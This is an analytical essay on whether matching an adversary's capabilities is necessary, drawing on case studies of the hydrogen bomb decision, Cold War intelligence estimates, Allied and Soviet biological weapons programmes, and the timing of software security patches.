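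The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. It also recommended making more fissile material and developing atomic weapons for battlefield use, so its members were not opposed to all nuclear arms. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, because there was no limit to its power and it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

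Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, led by the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the Russians were bound to build one sooner or later, and that restraint would then make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. The six committee members had anticipated this objection. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if Moscow ever used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They were prepared to accept that the Soviets would pursue the hydrogen bomb whatever America did, but disputed how much protection an American one would add. President Truman sided with the bomb's supporters in January 1950.

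The supporters were right about the threat. York found that the United States and the Soviet Union began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the timing shocked the United States again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. A true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955, although the six advisers had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade.

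York then asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Russians had gone ahead anyway.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| US holds back, most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| US holds back, worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

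In both hypothetical cases, the Soviet test of August 1953 takes place on schedule and shocks the United States into a crash programme. York assumed that this programme would take no longer than the real one had taken after Truman's decision, and thought that better computers and continuing research might have shortened it. He thought the Soviet bomb would have come later without the American test of 1952, which showed Soviet physicists that a much better design existed and produced fallout that may have given them clues to it.

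In the worst case, the two countries would have reached the hydrogen bomb within months of each other. York considered such a gap unimportant because it usually takes several years to turn a tested design into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have had a very powerful atomic bomb, tested by November 1952, and a large arsenal of smaller ones. If the United States had waited, Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took more interest in arms limits than their predecessors, might have agreed to do without the weapon. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

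He was writing with hindsight and long before the Soviet archives opened. His most probable case depends on how much the Russians learned from the American test, which he could only infer. His worst case is more persuasive because it avoids that inference and assumes the Russians would have succeeded on the date they actually did. It suggests that the threat and independence claims did not make the crash programme necessary, even though the first was true and the second largely true.

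### Bombers, missiles and the cameras that counted them

After twice underestimating Soviet scientists, American analysts began to overestimate Soviet bomber production. In July 1955 Western observers at an air show near Moscow thought they saw 28 heavy bombers of a new type. The Soviet air force had apparently flown some of the same aircraft past them twice. Analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, and Congress voted the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than the president had requested. In July 1956 the U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed none of the new bombers. The Soviet force never exceeded about 200 heavy bombers.

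The "missile gap" followed the same course. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American experts feared that it would soon have enough intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroy the US bomber force on the ground. A 1960 intelligence estimate, later published by the US State Department, considered three possible Soviet programmes. Under one, Moscow would be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in its first salvo.

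The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list different agencies' 1960 forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. The table compares these forecasts with later official estimates of the force.

| Date | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 10–25 (September 1961) |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

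The 1961 figure comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a National Intelligence Estimate that made a "sharp downward revision". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, later put the true number of long-range Soviet missiles at four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The United States then had about forty, more than the Soviet Union on either count.

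Photographs slowly settled the matter. In April 1960 an American working group reported that it could find only one operational ICBM site, at Tyuratam. But U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts who expected more sites could still suppose that the others lay outside the photographs. The flights stopped after the Russians shot one down in May. Corona, the first successful series of spy satellites, began returning film that August and gradually covered the areas the U-2 had missed. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap but could not publish his best evidence without revealing how he had got it, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Kennedy's administration learned within months of taking office that the gap was doubtful, and went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

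Part of the forecasting error was bad luck, because even an analyst who had known Moscow's plans exactly in 1960 would have predicted too many missiles. By October 1963 analysts had concluded that technical problems had interrupted the Soviet programme and that Soviet planners had reconsidered it during 1962, according to another estimate published by the US State Department.

In the later 1960s, American forecasts of Soviet deployments were too low. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared what American defence secretaries had predicted each year from 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The actual numbers were usually above even the top of the predicted range. Wohlstetter was arguing against the popular theory that the United States always exaggerated the threat and then built up its arms in response, and for that decade his comparison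 is strong evidence against it.

A rejoinder in The New York Review of Books maintained that twenty years of experience showed the reverse. The Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the official worst case, and pessimists in Washington habitually treated the worst case as the probable one. The two sides disagree partly because they cover different periods. Wohlstetter's series begins just after the missile gap was found not to exist, when analysts had good reason to avoid another false alarm, whereas the longer period includes both the bomber gap and the missile gap. The result also depends on whether one looks at the number of weapons or at what they can do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) found that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of the Soviet ICBM force in the 1970s, after years of underestimating its size.

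### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Before the Gulf War of 1991, most American analysts thought Iraq was five to ten years from a nuclear weapon. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and had reported nothing seriously wrong. President George H. W. Bush warned in November 1990 that people who thought Iraq still needed years might be underestimating the danger, and many critics saw his warning as war propaganda.

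He was closer to the truth than the analysts. After the war, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme that relied partly on a 1940s method of enriching uranium, which Western experts had thought too outdated for anyone to use. Many of the inspectors judged that Iraq had been one to three years from a bomb. Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a single weapon from its research reactor fuel. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began, but inspectors eventually identified more than twenty sites.

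That failure influenced the next estimate. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Much of the nuclear case concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement as a whole. That same month President George W. Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud.

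Weapons inspections, a safer way to find out what Iraq had, resumed there in November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for a few more months, but the invasion began within two weeks. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had started from the belief that Iraq was hiding weapons, partly because it had hidden so much before 1991, and had taken the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden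 them well.

### Which way the errors lean

American analysts erred in both directions. They overestimated the German bomb programme, the Soviet bomber force, the first Soviet ICBMs and Iraq's programmes in 2002. They underestimated Soviet progress on atomic and hydrogen bombs, the Soviet missile build-up of the later 1960s and Iraq's programmes before 1991. These cases are not a fair sample, because historians write more about notorious mistakes than about estimates that were roughly right. For example, the 1961 document that sharply cut the estimated number of Soviet ICBMs also reported that new evidence strongly supported the existing estimate for medium-range missiles.

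Missed threats and false alarms tend to alternate. Analysts who had missed a threat were readier to see the next one, and they seem to have become more cautious after an alarm proved false. People are therefore likely to be receptive to claims of a threat soon after a surprise, whatever the current evidence.

Financial and career incentives more consistently encouraged high estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a missile race, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds, which gave them a reason to forecast low. They made the lowest forecasts, yet even they expected too many missiles. The service intelligence offices often prevailed over the CIA in the 1950s, according to John Gresham, a military writer. Officials who miss a real threat can also expect an inquiry, as the CIA's analysts found after 1949, while those who exaggerate one can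 always say they were being cautious.

Secrecy made errors of both kinds harder to correct. The Soviet Union hid its atomic bomb in the 1940s and its shortage of missiles in the 1950s. Governments also kept evidence from their own people. Groves restricted the news about Germany, and Eisenhower could not use his photographs in public. The scientific advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until 1974, so Americans argued about the decision for 25 years without knowing what the advisers had said.

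Adversaries had reasons to mislead. Khrushchev had very few missiles when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. Saddam Hussein was reluctant to let Iran know how weak he was. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, and that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to develop abilities that nobody has.

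## Biological weapons programmes built in answer to an enemy, 1940 to 1992

Britain and the United States began their wartime work on biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease, because they feared that Germany would develop them first. The same fear also led them to work on the atomic bomb. The United States later built biological weapons and then publicly gave them up. This history is a good test of the independence claim because historians can compare how the country's enemies behaved in each period.

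### The German programme that hardly existed

The fear had some basis. American concern went back to the First World War, according to *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, the official report by George Merck, the drug company president who directed the early American work. In 1915 German agents in the United States infected horses and cattle about to be shipped to the Allies. Other German agents tried to infect the Romanian army's cavalry horses.

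Britain set up a secret research team in 1940 and tested anthrax on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed closed to the public until 1990. The Americans followed in 1942. In March 1944 Winston Churchill ordered anthrax bombs from the United States and called the order a first instalment. A factory in Indiana was ready to start production by the summer of 1945, but Germany had already surrendered, and the war with Japan ended before the factory made any weapons.

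Germany had nothing comparable. Geissler and Guillemin point out in *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II* that Hitler had prohibited the development of biological weapons. Nobody is sure why, but Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* mentions speculation that he was influenced by being gassed in the First World War or by a phobia of microbes.

Historians still disagree about whether everyone obeyed him. The SS ran an insect research station at the Dachau concentration camp, officially to protect German troops from disease. The ecologist Klaus Reinhardt found records there that he considers proof of offensive research, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Nazi Scientists Wanted to Use Mosquitoes to Send Diseases Behind Enemy Lines*. Erhard Geissler disagrees, maintaining that there is no evidence of any offensive German research after the First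 World War, as Arms Control Law's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* reports. Even if Reinhardt is right, the camp laboratory was very small compared with the Allied effort.

The threat claim was therefore false for Germany, as it was for most of the atomic bomb project. German restraint also did not depend on anyone else's. Hitler's ban stayed in place even though, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), German intelligence officers learned from Soviet prisoners of war that several Soviet institutes were working on biological weapons.

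### Japan and the start of the Cold War

The Allies were right to think that an enemy might use disease as a weapon, but the enemy that did so was Japan. Unit 731, a secret Japanese army organisation in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and Japanese forces attacked Chinese cities with plague and cholera. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), they also contaminated Soviet water sources.

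After the war, American officials shielded the unit's leaders from prosecution in return for their findings. They reasoned that the information mattered more to national security than a trial, and they wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. The Soviet army had already captured some of the unit's staff and documents.

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when hardly any other country had one. Zilinskas traces its origins to the epidemics that killed huge numbers of Russian soldiers and civilians during and after the First World War, and to the gas attacks that Russian troops had suffered. No foreign biological programme provoked it, but Smithson found that Moscow stepped up its work after learning what Japan had done and that the Americans, British and Canadians had worked together on such weapons during the war.

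The American programme also continued after the defeat of the enemy it was meant for. A 1946 memorandum advised President Truman that the country had to be ready to use both atomic and biological weapons, this time against the Soviet Union.

### Nixon gives the weapons up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The reason he gave was that their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and that they might start worldwide epidemics.

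His advisers had more practical reasons. Biological weapons take days to make anyone ill and depend on the weather, so they are of little use to a general. American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and so weakening the advantage the United States got from its expensive ones. The army's chemical and biological work had also become unpopular, particularly after thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas test in Utah in 1968.

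The United States gave up a substantial weapons programme. The New York Review of Books describes American preparations before 1969 as being on a scale for "continent-wide biological warfare". In early 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its stocks by 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, but it continued defensive research.

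Officials thought the country would still be protected. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It made no such provision for biological weapons, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly said much the same to his speechwriter William Safire. Six of the scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb had reasoned similarly in 1949.

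The decision also relied on a reassuring view of the Soviet Union. In 1969 the CIA believed that Soviet commanders were sceptical about biological weapons, kept some for retaliation and would have strong political reasons not to use them first. Smithson calls this "far off the mark". Her verdict is fair for the next twenty years but harsh for 1969, since by her own account Soviet military leaders had lost interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, once they had a large nuclear arsenal. The CIA may have been roughly right about what Soviet generals thought, and it could not have known that Soviet scientists were about to change the policy.

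### A treaty and a secret expansion

In the same statement, Nixon (1969) supported the aims of a British draft treaty to ban biological weapons. Moscow opposed the draft until 1971. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed two of Britain's provisions, a ban on research and on-site verification. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons.

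A few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes also made medical and veterinary products as cover. Smithson puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992. American officials thought he exaggerated how much it could produce.

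The Soviet programme stayed secret for about 18 years after the 1971 decision. American intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials.

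American and British leaders and diplomats privately raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. According to slides that Leitenberg prepared for CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Alibek delivered one official denial to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and decreed an end to the programme, but the officers who had run it kept their jobs. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

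### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after staff failed to replace a filter. People living and working downwind fell ill. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later identified at least 66 deaths. Soviet officials told local doctors that contaminated meat was to blame. Smithson reports that families could not attend the funerals.

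The programme had had accidents before. In 1937 a researcher who had unknowingly caught plague at work travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. In 1971 an outdoor test caused a smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh town of Aralsk. So far as historians know, the Soviet Union never used these weapons against an enemy, and Leitenberg dismisses an allegation that it did so at Stalingrad in 1942. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens, who did not know about the risk and had no say in it.

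Sverdlovsk also gave the Americans a strong clue. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants, including a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the patients. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that such complaints were harming the convention or destroying détente. Washington suspected a violation ten years before Pasechnik defected, but it had no right under the convention to inspect the site, could not prove a violation and had no idea how large the programme was.

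### Did Moscow think the renunciation was a sham?

Soviet officials often said that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Officers told scientists at military institutes about the convention and said the United States was breaking it. The KGB gave Biopreparat staff similar briefings but never showed them any evidence. Smithson writes that newly cleared scientists were told their research was only for defence against an aggressive American programme. Those who reached the next level of clearance learned that the work was offensive.

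If Soviet leaders believed this themselves, the expansion looks like a security dilemma in which American restraint failed because Moscow could not see it. The Americans had given them some reason to believe it. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, described how US intelligence passed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme after Nixon's announcement. The reports went through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the Americans, and through other channels. Garthoff noted that Soviet leaders intensified their own work at about the time they received the reports, and he asked whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever" in deceiving them.

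Leitenberg confirms that the deception took place. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965, and after November 1969 they added the claim that a secret programme was continuing. Other agencies knew nothing about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, some months before the Central Committee's decision. The timing is compatible with Garthoff's suspicion.

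Historians have become more doubtful that the operation mattered. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision. None of the officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it. Neither the Central Committee papers available to him nor any known version of the scientists' memorandum that led to the expansion mentions it. Soviet intelligence never identified a site for the supposed American work.

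This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Zilinskas acknowledges that the records from the time remain classified and that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made such decisions. But Soviet statements about American cheating are poor evidence that Moscow believed them. It had been inventing accusations of American germ warfare since 1949, and its own documents from 1953 describe how it fabricated the best-known ones, about the Korean War.

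The expansion also has a simpler explanation. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, largely because the state had backed the crank theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In 1971 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and several colleagues told the Central Committee that molecular biology could produce better weapons. Leitenberg thinks they wanted money for their field, and Zilinskas says Soviet bioscientists played "the military card". The Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic. Leitenberg adds that the end of the American programme gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage the United States would not have. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, later described the weapons as a surprise advantage that cost very little compared with others.

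The scientists' appeal was a version of the argument. They wanted laboratories and had found that they could get them funded by citing a military purpose. Leitenberg and Zilinskas still regard the programme's motives and purpose as unresolved, but on the evidence available, the independence claim was largely true of the Soviet Union after 1969. Moscow had enlarged its programme while the West was building biological weapons, but most of the growth came after the West had stopped.

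### What restraint cost and what matching would have gained

This is a hard case for advocates of restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to do the same but cheated on a vast scale for the rest of its existence. Setting a good example was not enough to stop the Soviet programme.

Soviet biological weapons mainly threatened America's allies and China. Leitenberg found that Soviet aircraft could not have delivered the weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Smithson, who relies more on Alibek, writes that Soviet plans assigned such weapons to missiles that could reach American cities. On either account, a major war in Europe could have included biological attacks for which nobody in the West had properly prepared. This lack of preparation was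 serious, but it came from poor intelligence, which an American stock of biological weapons would not have improved.

A matching biological arsenal would not have protected anyone from infection. Its only defensive use would have been to threaten retaliation, which nuclear weapons already did. A defender of matching could reply that a nuclear threat is hard to believe against a small or deniable attack, and Pasechnik suggested that Soviet doctrine may have included covert attacks on cities. But a government that does not know who attacked it cannot retaliate with biological weapons either. If it does know, it can respond to a small attack with conventional forces. Vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance would have done more for the people at risk, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows all of them.

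Matching the Soviet programme would also have had drawbacks. Soviet scientists had learned a great deal from the American programme, partly from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime effort, and partly from technical reports that the US Defense Department published or declassified. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precursor in American work before 1969. A longer American programme would have given Moscow more to copy. More laboratories would have meant more accidents, and the KGB's briefings about an American offensive programme would have been true. Alibek later wrote that he visited American sites on an official inspection in December 1991, saw that there was no offensive programme, and concluded that his superiors had lied to him. He resigned soon afterwards and defected within a year.

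The prospect of inspection seems to have been the only outside pressure that moved the Soviet leadership. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing a timetable for destroying its biological stockpiles. According to Leitenberg, it did so because negotiations on a treaty banning chemical weapons were likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet facilities. The military delayed the destruction for about three years and never intended to stop the research, so the pressure was at most a partial success.

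Biological sites are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. United Nations inspectors did uncover Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s, but Iraq had been defeated and had to admit them. Russia had more power to resist. It agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories to the Americans and British, then demanded matching access to American facilities abroad and argued about procedure until the talks collapsed in 1996. Governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft.

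## Patching software before attackers exploit it

Companies that investigate break-ins publish counts and dates every year, so the evidence in computer security is better than the evidence on Soviet motives, which historians have to work out from incomplete archives. The independence claim also holds for criminals and spies, who will attack however cautious defenders are, so the argument depends mostly on how much harm a faster patch prevents.

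A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a machine. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, so the first victims have nothing to install. Once a patch is out, attackers can find the mistake by comparing the new version of the software with the old one. Meanwhile, organisations can take the precaution of regression testing the patch before they install it, or take the shortcut of installing it at once.

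### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad patch

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) compared the expected costs of waiting and patching. The cost of waiting is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The cost of patching is the chance that the patch is faulty multiplied by the damage that would do, plus the labour of installing it. The cost of waiting rises as attack tools spread, while the cost of patching falls as other people install the patch and report problems. They advise patching as soon as waiting costs at least as much as patching.

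Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001 to find out how often patches are faulty. Only 112 of the flaws had a patch to judge. Software makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%, although not every revised patch would have harmed every user. The median time before a maker announced a problem with a patch was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. The rate of new problems dropped noticeably after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points. They could not give a general figure for the chance of attack, because it varies too much between organisations.

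An invented example shows how much the best installation date depends on the attackers' speed. In it, a break-in would cost a company $500,000 and a bad patch would cost it $50,000. For each installation date, the table gives the expected cost of a bad patch plus the expected cost of an attack before that date, ignoring labour.

| When the company installs | Chance of a bad patch | Chance of earlier attack, slow attackers | Total cost | Chance of earlier attack, fast attackers | Total cost |
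|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10% | 0% | $5,000 | 0% | $5,000 |
| After one day of testing | 4% | 0.01% | $2,050 | 0.3% | $3,500 |
| After 10 days | 3% | 0.05% | $1,750 | 3% | $16,500 |
| After 30 days | 2% | 1% | $6,000 | 8% | $41,000 |

Against slow attackers, the company does best to wait ten days. Against fast ones, a ten-day wait costs more than three times as much as installing the patch untested, so the speed claim is true. But testing for one day costs less than either. It saves $3,000 in expected damage from bad patches, which is 0.6% of the cost of a break-in, so skipping it saves money only if the chance of an attack that day is above 0.6%. The chance may well be higher for a server that anyone on the internet can reach, with a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, but it is far lower for most flaws on most machines.

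### How quickly attackers move

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known measure of attackers' speed. The measure, called time to exploit, is the average number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. *Time-To-Exploit* gives the two earliest figures below. The later ones come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

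| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

This series covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Most flaws are never attacked, as far as anyone knows, and the average excludes them. An average of −7 days therefore does not mean that attackers exploit a typical new flaw a week before its patch. The series doesn't show that there is no time left for testing, although people often quote it as proof.

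The average can fall below zero only if attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, and installing patches faster cannot stop those attacks. But the average can be negative even when most flaws are first attacked after their patches are released. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, yet a company that tested every patch for three days before installing it would have been in time for three of the four.

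Zero-days were already common when the average was 63 days. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 and found that attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available. For several others, the first known attack came years after the patch, and a few delays that long can raise an average considerably. By 2023 the share of zero-days had risen to 70% (97 of 138 flaws). The average therefore fell both because zero-days made up a larger share and because attackers were faster to exploit flaws that already had patches, and only the second change is a reason to patch sooner.

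Attacks that occur after a patch comes out are better evidence for the speed claim. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a patch was available, and three more did so afterwards. Mandiant counts this flaw as a zero-day in its series, but anyone who patched promptly was protected from the three later groups.

The pressure to patch quickly increased in 2026. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, The Record reported (Greig, 2026). They attributed the rise to quick attacks on serious flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days, and thought attackers might be using AI to analyse patches. In one case, a group was exploiting a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access tools, within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.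 A company that followed the 2002 advice to wait ten days would have been exposed to all six groups.

### What a month's delay costs

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, measured how delaying updates affects the success of real attacks. From more than 500 technical reports, they assembled a history of 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats between 2008 and early 2020. These are skilled groups, often working for governments, that persistently attack chosen targets. The researchers worked out which versions of five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, an imaginary company would have had installed each month under different updating policies. They counted a campaign as successful if it could exploit a version the company was running at the time.

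Most of their sources gave only the month of an attack, so they calculated each result twice. In the best case, the company always updates before an attack in the same month, and in the worst case it always updates after.

| Policy | Updates installed | Campaigns that succeed, best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22% | 58% |
| Every update, after one month | 357 | 58% | 64% |
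| Only after a flaw becomes public, with a month's delay | 44 | 61% | 67% |
| Every update, after three months | 350 | 72% | 75% |
| Every update, after seven months | 337 | 86% | 88% |

In the best case, a month's delay raises the risk of a break-in from 22% to 58%. That makes the risk 2.6 times as high and the odds (the chance that a break-in happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) 4.9 times as high. A three-month delay makes the odds 9.1 times as high. This strongly supports the speed claim when the alternative is a delay of months.

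The study gives much weaker support for skipping a short test. In the worst case, 58% of campaigns succeed even against a company that installs every update at once, because the attackers get in earlier in the same month. Most of the benefit of updating immediately therefore depends on what happens within a few weeks. The study's dates are only monthly, so it cannot show whether two days of testing would put a company at greater risk.

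Patching only known flaws protects nearly as well as installing every update a month late, with 12% of the updates. Installing every update immediately can protect much better. Di Tizio and colleagues recommend patching only known flaws to companies that have to delay anyway, since it leaves them with far fewer updates to test. One reason it works is that many updates fix no known flaw, and a new version may introduce new ones.

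The study has other limits. The five programs account for only 44% of the campaigns that used a software flaw, so the percentages are based on about 70 campaigns. All the figures are for a company that a skilled group has already chosen as a target. The researchers assumed that a campaign, once begun, continued until 2020, which makes late patching look more dangerous than it would be if campaigns ended sooner.

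Two of the researchers, Massacci and Di Tizio, drew a more combative conclusion in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023). More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw and often relied on deceptive emails. Of the campaigns that did exploit flaws, 77% used at least one that was already public. Massacci and Di Tizio argue that constant updating wears out IT departments for little benefit, and that makers of defective software should bear more of the cost. They also point out that the spies behind the SolarWinds attack got into their victims' networks through an update.

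Massacci and Di Tizio are right that patching is only part of security. Kutscher reports in *M-Trends 2026* that exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, so faster patching would not have changed how most of them started. But Massacci and Di Tizio also dismiss immediate updating as unrealistic. A survey used in the original study found that about a quarter of organisations updated weekly, and those organisations had good reason to keep doing so.

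### One hundred thousand flaws, few of them exploited

The number of software flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). This was more than double the 2025 figure (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*), and much of the growth came from AI tools that search old code. No organisation can rush out that many patches, and hardly any of the flaws need one urgently.

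Attackers are known to use only a percent or two of published software flaws on any of the counts below, though some attacks certainly go unnoticed. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period and down from 1.9% a year earlier. The US agency CISA keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, to which it added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The two lists differ mainly in coverage. In 2025 VulnCheck listed 884 flaws in the products of 518 suppliers, while CISA listed 245 from 99 suppliers, according to VulnCheck's *state of exploitation 2026*.

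The number of exploited flaws is growing, but more slowly than the number of published flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's monthly release in September 2026 covered 975 flaws, three of which attackers had already exploited. October's release covered 1,415, one of which had already been exploited.

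An organisation can therefore install patches for exploited flaws within hours or days, starting with machines that outsiders can reach, and test other patches as usual. Abdullahi recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, the machine's exposure and the effect its loss would have on the business, because nobody can tell from a severity score alone which flaws attackers will choose. CISA's three-day limit for the most serious flaws follows a similar logic.

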